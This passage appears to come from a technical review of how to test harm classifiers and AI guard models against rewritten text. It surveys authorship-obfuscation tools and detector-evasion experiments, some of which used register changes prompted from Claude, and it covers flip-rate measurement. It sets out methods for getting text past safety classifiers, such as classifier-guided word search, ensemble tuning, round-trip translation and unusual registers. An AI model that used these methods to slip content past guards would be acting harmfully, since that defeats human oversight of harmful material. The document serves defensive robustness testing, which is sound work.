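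Almishari and colleagues also tried translation, using longer chains than anyone before them and picking the intermediate languages at random. Among 1,000 candidates, correct matches fell to 42.5% after four languages, 31% after seven and 25% after nine. By then the text was poor, with an average rating of 2.85 out of 5, so they paid workers to repair the translations with the original in view. The repairs raised the rating to 4.12 without making the reviews easier to match. For the 31 authors whose reviews were all repaired, the classifier matched 19%, compared with 25% before the repairs and 74% for the original reviews.

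### Help from software

Kacmarcik and Gamon suggested that a program could show writers which words to use more or less often. Anonymouth, from the same university group as Brennan and colleagues, does this. The writer supplies the document, samples of their own writing and samples by other people. The program identifies the features that reveal who the writer is and suggests changes, which the writer makes by hand. This keeps a person in charge of the meaning, but it takes some tedious work and requires two collections of text that many people do not have. Almishari and colleagues gave the need for those collections as a reason to hire strangers instead. According to the replication study, Anonymouth is no longer maintained and is virtually unusable on current operating systems.

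Fully automatic rewriting had its first large trial in 2016 at PAN, a series of research competitions on digital text forensics. Potthast, Hagen and Stein organised the task and reported the results in *Author Obfuscation* (2016). Three teams submitted obfuscators. One used round-trip translation, and another replaced frequent words with synonyms. The most successful obfuscator measured general features of the text, such as sentence length, and applied rules to push them towards average values.

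The organisers ran the obfuscators' output through 44 authorship verifiers. When a verifier had correctly judged two texts to be by the same person, altering one of them with the best obfuscator reversed that decision about 47% of the time on average. The organisers treated the quality of the rewritten text separately, so a high reversal rate does not show that the text still made sense.

These verifiers came from earlier PAN competitions and were not designed to handle disguised writing. They also look for similarity, so almost any change to a text pushes them towards the answer the rewriter wants. A harm classifier that passes whatever it does not recognise as harmful has the same bias. Testing it only on harmless texts in odd styles will not reveal the bias, because those texts would mostly pass anyway.

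### Choosing rewriters for a test

Developers often compare several guard models on ordinary text, pick the best and test only that one for robustness. The authorship results are a reason to test all the serious candidates on rewritten text, because the ranking may change. Robustness to one rewriter also doesn't establish robustness to another. Of the three classifiers that Brennan and colleagues used, the synonym-based one would have looked the most robust if tested only on translation, but an hour's work by amateurs reduced its accuracy to chance.

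Human rewriting is cheap enough to include routinely. At the rate Almishari and colleagues paid, five versions each of 200 requests would cost $120. Wages have risen since 2014, and harmful material requires willing, properly briefed workers, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a guard. Their procedure needs few changes: several rewriters per text, a different set of people to check the meaning, and the removal of rewrites that fail the check. Round-trip translation is even cheaper and can be run on every text in the collection, as long as someone reads a sample of the output.

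## Rewriting guided by the classifier or done by language models

A rewriter who can submit drafts to the classifier, or to a copy of it, can keep only the changes that work. Between 2017 and 2021, authorship researchers built several programs that do this. Language models have since made it easy to restyle a whole text fluently, with or without a classifier to guide the changes.

### Searching for words that change the verdict

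*A Girl Has No Name* (Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) introduces one of these programs, Mutant-X. It is a genetic algorithm, a search that makes random changes to a pool of candidates, keeps the best and repeats. Each round has four steps.

1. The program makes five altered copies of every document in the pool, replacing 5% of the words in each. It picks the words at random, leaving names alone, and chooses each replacement from up to five words that occur in similar contexts.
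2. It cuts some pairs of copies at a random point and swaps their second halves.
3. It scores every copy on how well it hides the author and how much it resembles the original.
4. It keeps the five copies with the highest scores and starts the next round from them.

A run ends when the classifier names somebody else, or after 25 rounds. The program does 100 runs and returns the successful version closest to the original. The score of a version $x$ is

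$$F(x) = \frac{1}{0.75\,C(x) + 0.25\,(1 - M(x))}$$

where $C(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives the true author and $M(x)$ is the METEOR score. METEOR runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words two texts share, counting synonyms as matches. With these weights, a version that lowers the true author's probability by 0.1 can lose almost 0.3 of METEOR and still come out ahead. The search is also expensive. At these settings it can score about 60,000 versions of a single document.

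Mahmood and colleagues tested Mutant-X on blog posts and on essays by the writers Brennan and colleagues had recruited. The tests used two classifiers, a random forest with the Writeprints-Static features and a neural network that took the words themselves as input.

| Texts | Random forest, before | After | Neural network, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, 5 authors | 87% | 23% | 73% | 53% |
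| Essays, 10 authors | 69% | 10% | 59% | 25% |
| Blogs, 5 authors | 93% | 69% | 97% | 85% |
| Blogs, 10 authors | 87% | 48% | 86% | 41% |

Accuracy dropped by an average of 37 percentage points. Three leading obfuscators from the PAN competitions, which did not consult the classifier, lowered it by an average of 14 points in the same tests. The blog classifiers lost less accuracy than the essay classifiers in three of the four comparisons, possibly because they had 80 training texts per author rather than 12.

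The quality of the rewrites is harder to judge. Mahmood and colleagues thought the changes usually made sense, as when "provide services" became "give services". But "toolbox" became "wrench", and "If this is a fact" became "If this is a hunch", which they called a fairly subtle change. In *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) read 81 sentences that Mutant-X and its rivals had all altered, and accepted only 32% of the Mutant-X versions as paraphrases. Mutant-X had introduced 19 words with the opposite meaning, such as "less" for "more" and "harder" for "easier". They were comparing it with their own program, but reversed meanings are clear errors. Odd substitutions may also reveal that a text has been rewritten, a possibility that Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) explore in *A Girl Has A Name*.

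This weakness matters more when the target is a harm classifier. Swapping "more" for "less" barely makes an essay look less like its author's work, so a search against an authorship classifier gains little from changing the meaning. But a good harm classifier responds to meaning, and the easiest way to lower its score is to make the text less harmful. Unless people checked the results, the same search would tend to produce harmless texts and count the classifier's correct verdicts on them as failures.

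### Choosing among paraphrases

Gröndahl and Asokan's own program, ParChoice, generates paraphrases in one step and chooses among them in another. To generate them, it first varies the grammar of a sentence, for instance turning active verbs into passive ones or "John didn't see Mary" into "I don't think that John saw Mary". It then applies simple rules for commas, contractions and verbs such as "should" and "must", and looks up replacements in two databases of paraphrases and synonyms. Finally, it can correct spelling mistakes or add ones that the target author makes. The program combines these options freely, so a sentence with two possible grammatical forms, three choices for one word and four for another has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 versions.

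A classifier then rates the versions, and ParChoice picks the one for which the target author's probability most exceeds the true author's. A rewriter may not have access to the classifier that will judge the text, so Gröndahl and Asokan varied what ParChoice had access to. They used four collections of sentences, each with a two-way classification task: the sex of a restaurant reviewer, the age group of a blogger, which of two bloggers wrote the sentence, and whether the speaker was Obama or Trump. The classifier under attack, a neural network, averaged 80% accuracy on the original sentences.

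| What ParChoice used to choose between versions | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The classifier under attack, or one of the same design | 44 points |
| A simpler classifier trained on the same data | 31 points |
| A simpler classifier trained on different data | 26 points |
| Nothing: versions chosen at random | 9 points |

The 26 points in the third row are the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to protect a classifier by keeping it secret. That rewriter had never seen the classifier or its training data, yet achieved more than half the effect of a rewriter who had. Choosing paraphrases at random had a much smaller effect, so most of the damage came from choosing well among them.

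ParChoice kept meaning better than Mutant-X, though not well. Gröndahl and Asokan accepted 60% of its versions of the same 81 sentences. Twenty volunteers, most not native English speakers, rated its rewrites of restaurant reviews at 2.7 out of 5 for similarity of meaning. Typical errors came from picking the wrong sense of a word, as when "man" became "mankind". When the researchers corrected such errors by hand in 100 sentences from the reviews, the rewrites still lowered the classifier's score by 31 points. Bad paraphrases therefore account for only a small part of the effect on those reviews.

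On whole essays by five authors, ParChoice changed a quarter of the sentences and misled the classifier on 47% of the essays it had previously got right. Mutant-X changed 72% of the sentences and succeeded 60% of the time. Running Mutant-X only on the essays where ParChoice had failed raised the overall success rate to 77%.

### Training a network against the classifier

In *A4NT*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2017) treated changing a text's style as translation. Translation software normally learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but nobody has a large collection of teenagers' blog posts paired with adult versions, so Shetty et al. trained two networks against each other. One rewrites teenagers' sentences, and the other, a classifier, learns to tell the rewrites from sentences written by adults. As the classifier improves, the rewriter has to produce more convincing adult prose.

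Left to itself, the rewriting network could ignore its input and produce any adult-sounding sentence. Shetty and colleagues prevented this by training it to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

$$L = w_1 L_{\text{style}} + w_2 L_{\text{meaning}} + w_3 L_{\text{language}}$$

The first penalty is high when the classifier does not classify the output as adult writing. A companion network that translates from adult to teenage style supplies the second by estimating the probability of recovering the original sentence from the new one. If the new sentence has lost information, that probability is low and the penalty is high. The third is high when a language model trained on adults' posts assigns the sentence a low probability, which discourages broken grammar.

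Shetty and colleagues reported results as F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses. On blog posts, the version that hid authors best cut the classifier's F1 from 0.88 to 0.08 for age and from 0.75 to 0.39 for sex, where guessing would score about 0.5. That version measured meaning differently, by the distance between numerical summaries of the original and rewritten sentences, and its output no longer resembled the input. Versions that used the companion network also pushed the scores below guessing, and the simplest of them kept the meaning much better.

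An F1 of 0.08 is in one sense too low to hide the author's group, because the program imitated the other group. When there are only two groups, a classifier that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right, and anyone who knew that the author had used this program could reverse the classifier's answer.

A4NT's results also look weaker in Gröndahl and Asokan's tests. They used single sentences, which give classifiers less evidence, and A4NT reduced accuracy on age by 10 points, from 62%. They accepted 44% of its age rewrites as paraphrases, but nearly all of those were sentences A4NT had copied unchanged. Without the copies, the share fell to 2%. On the much smaller collection of political speeches, A4NT reduced accuracy by 53 points but preserved almost none of the meaning.

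### Why tuned rewrites fail against other classifiers

Gröndahl and Asokan retrained the random forest on the same essays with the same features. Training involves chance, so the new forest differed slightly from the old one. That difference alone reduced Mutant-X's success rate from 60% to 17% and ParChoice's from 47% to 20%. The success rate of a PAN obfuscator that did not use the classifier rose from 13% to 20%.

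Mahmood and colleagues had already found the same weakness by passing their rewritten essays to other classifiers.

| Classifier judging the rewrites | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The random forest that Mutant-X had consulted | 87% | 23% |
| Support vector machine, same features | 90% | 90% |
| Random forest, features extended with word sequences | 77% | 63% |
| Support vector machine, extended features | 63% | 73% |
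| Neural network | 73% | 77% |
| Vote of six classifiers | 93% | 90% |

Judging by the percentages, the test set had about 30 essays, so the apparent gains in two rows amount to three essays and one essay, respectively, and could be due to chance. The difference between the first two rows is much too large to be explained that way.

For example, changing "which" to "that" twice in the note that Ann or Bea might have written moved its attribution from Ann to Bea. A second classifier that counted only "but" and commas would put the note at a distance of 0.50 from Ann and 1.25 from Bea both before and after the changes, because it ignores the words that the rewriter altered.

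Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, found the same mismatch in real classifiers. The random forest's five most important features included the letter "a", the digit 1 and the words "is" and "had". The top five for one part of a support vector machine trained on the same Writeprints features were "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that", none of which were in the random forest's top five. Mutant-X also stops as soon as the classifier attributes the text to the wrong author, which leaves the text only just across that classifier's decision boundary.

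Imitation transfers even less well than obfuscation. When ParChoice rewrote text by each of five bloggers to imitate each of the others, it succeeded for 15 of the 20 pairs against the neural network that guided the rewriting, but for only one pair against a network of a different design.

A rewrite tuned to one guard model may work on another built from the same base model more often than the authorship results suggest. Haroon and colleagues cite research showing that transfer depends partly on how similar the two classifiers are, and two such guard models may have more in common than a random forest and a support vector machine.

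### Tuning against several classifiers at once

Haroon and colleagues kept Mutant-X's search and replaced the classifier that guides it. They trained ten support vector machines, each on 30 features drawn at random from the Writeprints set, and had them vote. No single machine is very accurate, but a rewrite that gets past the vote must have changed features of many kinds. They also made the search run for all its rounds instead of stopping at the first success.

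They tested the rewritten essays on 11 classifiers, some of which used different features or came from a separate authorship program. Rewrites tuned to the ensemble succeeded 38.0% of the time on average across all 11, compared with 21.7% for those tuned to a random forest and 18.3% for those tuned to a single support vector machine. Leaving out the classifier that guided each search measures transfer better.

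| Classifier guiding the search | Success against that classifier | Average success against the other ten | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One support vector machine | 93.7% | 10.7% | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 28.2% (retrained) | 21.1% | 0.42 |
| Ensemble of ten | 71.9% (retrained) | 34.6% | 0.36 |

Rewrites guided by the ensemble fooled unfamiliar classifiers about three times as often as those guided by a single support vector machine, but two thirds of them still failed. Only 15.8% succeeded against logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. These rates count every wrong attribution, including any the classifier would have made on the original essay, so they are probably somewhat too high, and comparisons between rows are more reliable.

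The lower METEOR score also complicates that comparison. Haroon and colleagues think rewrites need more substantial changes to be transferable. But changing more words would mislead more classifiers even if the ensemble chose those words no better, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

They also expected ensembles whose members disagreed more to work better, but these worked worse. Their explanation is that a divided vote produces a low confidence score even when the attribution is right, so the score is a poor guide to which changes help Mutant-X. A developer building a similar test from several harm classifiers should not assume that the most varied set is the best.

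### Rewriting by language models

Replacing one word at a time leaves the structure of a text intact. Two systems published in 2024, JAMDEC and StyleRemix, use language models to make larger changes. JAMDEC uses a small model to write many versions of a sentence around its keywords, then discards those that alter the meaning or read badly. StyleRemix identifies the features that stand out in an author's style, such as formality or sentence length, and uses small add-on modules to steer a larger model's rewriting away from them.

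In many attribution studies, the task is now to identify which language model wrote a text, rather than which person, using neural networks that take the words directly as input. Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, trained such a classifier on news articles from eight models and tested it on 500 English texts that they had rewritten in two ways. Mutant-X lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 9 points, depending on which model had written the text, with an average of just under 4. Translation into French and back lowered it by 4 to 17 points, with an average of 11.5.

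Two passes through free translation software reduced the classifier's accuracy more than Mutant-X's elaborate search did. Rao and colleagues ran Mutant-X with its default settings, so it had probably tuned its rewrites to a different classifier. Mahmood and colleagues had suggested another reason, that swapping a word for a similar one hardly changes a neural network's input, because the network represents words with similar uses in similar ways. Translation also changes sentence structure.

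In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their program, ForgePrint, the harder task of rewriting one language model's summary so that classifiers would attribute it to another model the researchers had chosen. They trained the classifiers on summaries of the same documents by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. Before rewriting, the classifiers identified the right model 85.9% of the time. A company could use such a program to pass off a cheap model's work as an expensive one's.

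ForgePrint learns in two stages. A fairly large language model first produces several rewrites of each summary, following instructions that describe how the two models' habits differ. The researchers' own classifier picks the rewrite $c$ with the largest margin

$$m(c) = p(T \mid c) - \max_{y \neq T} p(y \mid c)$$

which is the probability of the target model $T$ minus that of its closest rival. A much smaller model then learns to produce such rewrites in a single attempt. In the last part of its training, the researchers ranked its outputs first by whether they were faithful to the facts and only then by the margin. Once trained, it needs no classifier.

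The classifiers used for the final test had not been used in any of these steps. Across news, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to guides, they attributed 60.8% of ForgePrint's rewrites to the chosen model, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier method. On an automatic measure of faithfulness to the source document, ForgePrint scored about the same as a large model prompted with a few examples, and its success rate barely changed when only rewrites of similar faithfulness were compared.

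This is a much better rate of transfer than Mutant-X achieved, although the comparison is loose. Yuan and colleagues' classifier was trained on text from the same four models and on the same kinds of document as the test classifiers, which a rewriter might not be able to arrange in practice. ForgePrint probably transferred better because it learned habits that distinguish the models, whereas Mutant-X exploited the peculiarities of one classifier.

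Harm classifiers usually have only two labels, so the most relevant figure from this experiment is how often its classifiers predicted any wrong source. They did so for 85.7% of summaries rewritten by ForgePrint, 61% and 66% of those rewritten by two older programs with no special training for the task, and about 14% of untouched summaries. Moving a text away from its original style is evidently much easier than giving it a particular new one.

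Claude was the hardest model to imitate, with an average success rate of 39.7%. Success also varied by subject, from 5% on scientific papers to 70% on news. When the news classifiers could also answer "Gemma", the family the small rewriting model belongs to, success fell from 70% to 41%, perhaps because some of the rewrites now sounded like Gemma. Further training largely fixed this problem. The new version made summaries written by Gemma pass as a commercial model's 68% of the time, even against classifiers with the extra label.

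### Changing the register

AI-text detectors classify a text as written by a person or by a language model. Like harm classifiers, they have two labels and have to handle styles missing from their training data. In the Voight-Kampff task of the ELOQUENT competition, participants try to make language models write texts that these detectors label as human-written.

The team that won the 2025 competition translated its texts into Hindi and back and told the model to leave in some imperfections. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, report that this no longer works against a detector trained on such texts, which missed at most 2.5% of them. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 write in the English of early twentieth-century novels. Two detectors with that extra training missed 50% and 64% of the results. When the model first wrote a sample paragraph in the old style to follow,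 the detectors missed 70% and 80%. Galat and Rizoiu's entries took the top five places in the 2026 competition.

Old-fashioned prose does not evade every detector, however. Three detectors without the extra training missed only 5% of the plain period style and 19% of the two-step version. A stripped-down "caveman" English got past those three detectors 93% of the time, but never past the detector with the extra training.

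Directly imitating human writing did not help evade detection. When Claude was told to match five human texts from the detectors' training data, the detectors with extra training missed at most 0.6% of the results. Galat and Rizoiu conclude that detectors are weakest on text unlike their training data and strongest where they have seen many examples. However, the "caveman" results show that making text unusual is not enough by itself to evade detection.

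These experiments used 20 topics and one language model. Claude wrote from a topic instead of rewriting an existing text, so there was no original meaning to check its output against.

### Which rewriters to include

| Rewriter | Knowledge of the classifier | Cost | Loss of meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant-X | Its probability for every draft | Up to about 60,000 drafts per document | High: 32% of altered sentences acceptable | 87% to 23% on the classifier consulted; often none on others |
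| Mutant-X with an ensemble | None, but similar training data | The same search, plus ten small classifiers | Probably higher still | 35% success on unfamiliar classifiers |
| ParChoice | None, but a substitute classifier helps | Many paraphrases per sentence | Moderate: 60% acceptable | 26 to 44 points of accuracy on single sentences |
| A4NT | None, but similar training data | Training a network for each change of style | High, except where it copies | F1 for age from 0.88 to 0.08 at best |
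| Translation and back | None | Two passes through translation software | Usually low with modern software | 4 to 17 points |
| ForgePrint | None, but texts from the same models | Training once, then one pass | About the same as ordinary prompted rewriting | True source hidden in 86% of cases |
| Change of register | None | One or two requests to a language model | Unmeasured | From 0% to 93% missed, depending on the register and the detector |

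A test of a harm classifier should include language-model rewriting in several registers, alongside human rewriting and translation. Language-model rewriting also costs little to run and requires no knowledge of the classifier. Some of the registers should be rare in the training data. The developer should report each register separately, because an average over "caveman" English and period prose would have hidden the most useful result in Galat and Rizoiu's experiments.

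The developer also has full access to the classifier, which most outside rewriters lack. A search guided by the classifier's scores estimates the worst case. ParChoice's method suits this search better than Mutant-X's because it generates paraphrases before choosing among them, so people can remove the unfaithful ones before the classifier scores any. The developer needs to run a new search for every classifier under consideration, because rewrites tuned to one classifier would make the others look more robust than they are, as the support vector machine did when it stayed at 90%.

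A4NT and the original Mutant-X can be left out of robustness tests. Language models now write better paraphrases than either, so a classifier's success against these two methods would be little evidence that it is robust.

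## Measuring whether a classifier survives restyling

After choosing the rewriters, the tester has to count how often they change the classifier's verdict and check that each change is the classifier's error, not the rewriter's. The procedure has six steps.

1. Collect harmful texts, label them under the policy, and list in advance the kinds of change that should leave a label alone.
2. Have each rewriter produce several versions of every text.
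3. Check that every version keeps the original's meaning and deserves the same label. Repair or discard those that fail.
4. Run the classifier on the originals and the versions, at the threshold it will have in use.
5. Compare the verdict on each version with the verdict on its own original.
6. Do the same with harmless texts, using the same rewriters.

Comparing the verdicts on each text before and after rewriting shows changes that cancel out in an average. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful texts as first written and 86 after rewriting. The net drop is four texts, but the classifier might have missed ten texts only after rewriting and six others only before it, in which case 16 verdicts depended on style.

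The list in step 1 stops the tester from deciding afterwards that an awkward result doesn't count. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a test of language models as judges, for which the researchers fixed such a list before running any model. Turning "some" into "all" or dropping a hedge counted as a change of meaning, while changing the length or formatting did not. The researchers included length and formatting because earlier studies had found that both sway model judges, so a test without them would have made the judges look better than they were.

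### Evasion, soundness and sensibleness

PAN, whose competitions tested automatic obfuscators from 2016, judges them on three criteria. An obfuscator is safe if forensic analysis of its output does not reveal the original author, sound if the output keeps the meaning of the original, and sensible if the output is well-formed and inconspicuous. "Safety" here refers to the writer's anonymity, which is confusing in a discussion of harmful text, so "evasion" is a better word. A rewrite evades a harm classifier if the classifier classifies the original correctly but the rewrite incorrectly.

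Each of these criteria is easy to meet on its own. A program that returns its input unchanged preserves the meaning and reads as naturally as the original, but does nothing to evade detection. One that replaces every text with a weather forecast evades detection very well and reads naturally, but loses the meaning. A third might preserve the meaning but write in broken sentences.

*Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018* (Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues, 2018) compares the seven obfuscators entered since 2016. The table names each obfuscator after the first member of its team. Higher numbers in the two evasion columns mean more evasion, and sensibleness is graded from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail).

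| Obfuscator | Evasion: average impact | Evasion: 2018 score | Sensibleness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro | 0.45 | 474 | 2–3 | Incorrect |
| Mihaylova | 0.39 | 466 | 4 | Incorrect |
| Rahgouy | 0.35 | 355 | 3 | Passable |
| Keswani | 0.37 | 297 | 5 | Incorrect |
| Bakhteev | 0.25 | 291 | 4 | Incorrect |
| Mansoorizadeh | 0.15 | 209 | 2 | Correct to passable |
| Kocher | 0.22 | 108 | 1–2 | Passable |

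The two most evasive programs failed on soundness, and the two most readable ones evaded least because they changed little. The grades are rough, since one person read three texts per program, but they still help identify cases where evasion means very little. Rahgouy's program did best of the two entered in 2018, but Potthast and colleagues warn that it removed large parts of the original texts.

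Sensibleness matters less than soundness in a test of a harm classifier. A chatbot can often answer a clumsy request, so clumsiness alone is no reason to discard a rewrite. Clumsiness is still worth recording, because an odd-looking rewrite is easier to flag by other means.

### Why PAN replaced average impact

In 2016 and 2017, PAN measured evasion by average impact. If a verifier recognised a share $r$ of the same-author pairs before obfuscation and $r'$ after, and $r'$ was lower, the impact was

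$$\frac{r - r'}{r}$$

Average impact is the mean of this value over all the verifiers. The best obfuscator of 2016 had a reported average impact of 47%.

Averaging impact across verifiers can overstate an obfuscator's success, because a weak verifier makes so few correct decisions that losing even one gives a high impact. If one verifier recognises two pairs out of 100 and loses one of them, and another recognises 80 and loses eight, the impacts are 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, mostly because of the weak verifier, although the obfuscator reversed only nine of 82 correct decisions, or 11%.

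Average impact also gave near-duplicate verifiers the same weight as independent ones. One team entered a verifier in 2013 and an improved version in 2014, so its approach had twice the influence of anyone else's. Someone who wanted to promote an obfuscator could have submitted many variants of a verifier that it fooled. The measure didn't adjust for the difficulty of each case either.

The 2018 score awards points for each reversed decision and weights them by three quantities:

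$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{d}\sum_{v}\big(c(v,d) - c(v,o(d))\big)\; e(v)\, g(v)\, u(d)$$

Here $d$ is a pair of texts by one author, $o(d)$ is the same pair after obfuscation, and $c$ is 1 when verifier $v$ is right and 0 when it is wrong. An obfuscator's score therefore rises when it turns a right answer into a wrong one and falls when it does the reverse.

The effectiveness $e(v)$ is twice the verifier's accuracy minus one, or zero if that is negative, so a verifier that guesses has an effectiveness of zero. Suppose the weak verifier above also gets 100 out of 100 different-author pairs right, because it nearly always answers "different". Its accuracy is 51% and its effectiveness is 0.02. If the stronger verifier gets 80 of those pairs right, its accuracy is 80% and its effectiveness is 0.6, so fooling it counts 30 times as much.

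The coverage $g(v)$ gives less weight to verifiers that make similar errors. It is 1 for a verifier whose errors are unlike any other's, and about a half for each of two that make the same errors. The team with two similar entries got 0.59 for each. The last weight, $u(d)$, is the share of verifiers that got the pair right before obfuscation, with better and more distinctive verifiers counting for more. Fooling a verifier on an easy pair therefore raises the score more than fooling it on a doubtful one.

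Figures from Potthast and colleagues show that Rahgouy overtakes Keswani and Mansoorizadeh overtakes Kocher under the new score, although they wrote that the ranking was unchanged. The best score, 474, was 43% of the 1,093 points that an obfuscator would earn by reversing every correct decision. The organisers also tested the score's stability by adding 40 fake verifiers that guessed at random, and then 40 slightly altered copies of real ones. The order of the obfuscators on each collection of texts hardly changed.

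Tests of harm classifiers have the opposite arrangement, with a few classifiers and many rewriters, but similar problems. Three differently worded instructions to the same language model are near-duplicates, so averaging their results with those of one human rewriter gives the model three quarters of the weight. Reporting each rewriter separately avoids this without a formula. Proportional losses mislead here too, because a classifier that catches ten texts before rewriting and misses one of them afterward has the same 10% loss as one that catches 90 and then misses nine. Reports should give the catch rates before and after rewriting beside any measure of change.

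### Checking that the meaning survived

A classifier is right to pass a rewrite that is no longer harmful, but if every rewrite is assumed to be harmful, that pass is counted as a miss. Even a few such rewrites can greatly inflate the measured miss rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rewrites are no longer harmful, and the classifier passes all 30. It also passes 20 of the 970 that are still harmful. The raw count is 50 misses, or 5%, but 60% of those are correct passes. The true miss rate is 20 out of 970, or 2.1%.

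The easiest way to check whether a rewrite keeps its meaning is a word-overlap score such as METEOR. Mutant-X used METEOR but still replaced "more" with "less". Changing one word barely lowers the overlap, even if it reverses the meaning of the sentence. In *Evaluating Safety, Soundness and Sensibleness of Obfuscation Systems*, Liebeck, Modaresi and Conrad (2016) applied a related score to three obfuscators from PAN's 2016 competition. It matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, averages the similarities and scales the result to a maximum of 5. The score ignores word order, so "Lock the door and don't open it" and "Open the door and don't lock it" would get full marks as paraphrases. One obfuscator averaged 4.04, but human readers gave a sample of its output 0.57 out of 2 for comprehensibility, and some of its English sentences contained stray German words.

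Overlap scores can also be low when the meaning hasn't changed, since a request turned into slang or verse may share few words with the original. A tester who discards rewrites with low overlap will remove the most thoroughly restyled versions and keep the near-copies, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

Embedding similarity is meant to solve this by comparing lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. A program learns the numbers from the contexts in which words occur, so "car" and "automobile" get similar numbers. But opposites also occur in similar contexts, so "more" may be close to "less". Comparing whole sentences doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved either, and the version of A4NT that used this comparison produced text that no longer resembled its input.

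A language model acting as judge can detect a reversed instruction, but its reliability needs checking. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write paraphrases and to decide which of them kept the meaning. The researchers tested its judgment on 1,379 pairs of ordinary sentences that people had already rated for similarity. Of the 301 pairs the model accepted, 64% had the rating the researchers wanted, at least 4 out of 5. All but 18 of the others were rated at least 3. Accepting a pair only when the model was at least 98% confident raised the proportion to 92%, but the model then found just 6.5% of the true paraphrases.

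A paraphrase that slightly changes a sentence's meaning can also change how harmful it is. In one example from Pinneri and Louizos, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and a guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The original could be a demand to close a border, while the new version could come from an office security manual. In another, a sentence about people being required to return to their "respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", a familiar insult, and the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. Because the meaning changed in both examples, it is at least debatable whether either change in score counts as a failure of the guard.

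Long texts are even harder to rewrite without changing their meaning. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) reports a pilot in which language models rewrote 28 whole research papers. None of the rewrites passed the checks on meaning. Some had altered hedges, and others presented intended work as finished. The researchers then switched to rewriting and checking one paragraph at a time. Their automatic checker accepted 70.5% of the edits in one experiment. A person who read 20 of the accepted presentation changes found them all valid, but 20 is too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

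Researchers still judge the other methods against human readers, although human readers disagree too. Liebeck and colleagues' three annotators largely agreed on which passages were incomprehensible, but agreed less on whether a passage was fully or only partly clear. Human review is also limited to languages the reviewers can read. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) had two models check every rewrite in their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench. A person also read all 580 of the originally planned rewrites, rejecting none and repairing one. Nobody on the team could read the Swahili and Amharic versions added later, so they relied on the model judges and on translations back into English.

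A sensible approach is to have software discard the obvious failures, then have people read every rewrite that changed the classifier's output and a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because reading only the rewrites that changed the output would remove bad rewrites from that group but not from the other. The readers should not know the classifier's output, and they should judge separately whether the content is the same and which label the new version should get under the policy.

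### Flip rates and the worst case

Researchers use "flip rate" for two different quantities. Let $x_i$ be one of $n$ original texts, $x_{ij}$ the $j$-th of its $k$ rewrites, and $f$ the classifier's verdict. The average flip rate is the share of all rewrites that change the verdict:

$$F = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_{ij}) \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

where the bold 1 stands for one if the verdicts differ and zero if they agree. Demirkiran and Ernstberger report a figure of this type for each kind of rewrite. Pinneri and Louizos instead report the worst case over a set of rewrites, which is the share of originals with at least one rewrite that changes the verdict:

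$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_{ij}) \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

$W$ is never smaller than $F$, and adding rewrites can raise $W$ but never lower it. A worst case over 15 paraphrases is therefore not comparable with one over five, so a study that reports $W$ has to give the number of rewrites per text.

The gap between the two can be large. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful texts in each of five styles, the share it catches in all five depends on whether it misses the same texts every time.

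| Where the misses fall | Caught in all five styles |
|---|---|
| On the same texts in every style | 90% |
| Independently | 59% |
| On different texts in every style | 50% |

The middle figure is $0.9^5$. In that case, someone who tries all five wordings gets 41% of harmful texts past a classifier that its developer could accurately call 90% reliable in every style. With ten independent styles, the share caught in all of them drops to 35%.

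If a classifier misses the same texts across styles, their content is hard for it however people phrase it, and adding more styles to the training data will probably not help much. If it misses different texts in different styles, the misses come from style or chance, and someone trying to evade the classifier gains from rewriting a text again.

A text that scores just above the threshold can flip after a trivial change, which is much less alarming than a flip from near certainty. Pinneri and Louizos therefore sort the original texts into three bands by the guard's score. For the larger version of Llama Guard 3, 0.25% of the texts confidently classified as safe flipped under at least one paraphrase, as did 83% of the ambiguous texts and 50% of those confidently classified as unsafe. Their overall figure of 44.5% is the unweighted average of the three bands, not the share of all texts that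 flipped.

### Subtracting the flips that style did not cause

Scattered flips can occur without any restyling. Language models sometimes give different answers to the same input, and a stray space can change how a model divides a text into tokens. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured this background rate with a placebo edit that only added a space at the end of a request and collapsed double spaces. The placebo-adjusted flip rate is the flip rate for a real rewrite minus the rate for the placebo.

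Results for two of their guards show why the adjustment matters. Rewriting users' requests tersely changed 12.9% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts and only 2.0% of Safiron's, but the placebo changed 12.7% and 0.4%, respectively. Subtracting the placebo rates leaves 0.2 percentage points due to terse wording for gpt-oss-120b and 1.6 for Safiron. So gpt-oss-120b looked six times worse but was less sensitive to wording. It is still an unreliable guard, and a tester should report the placebo rate as a separate defect.

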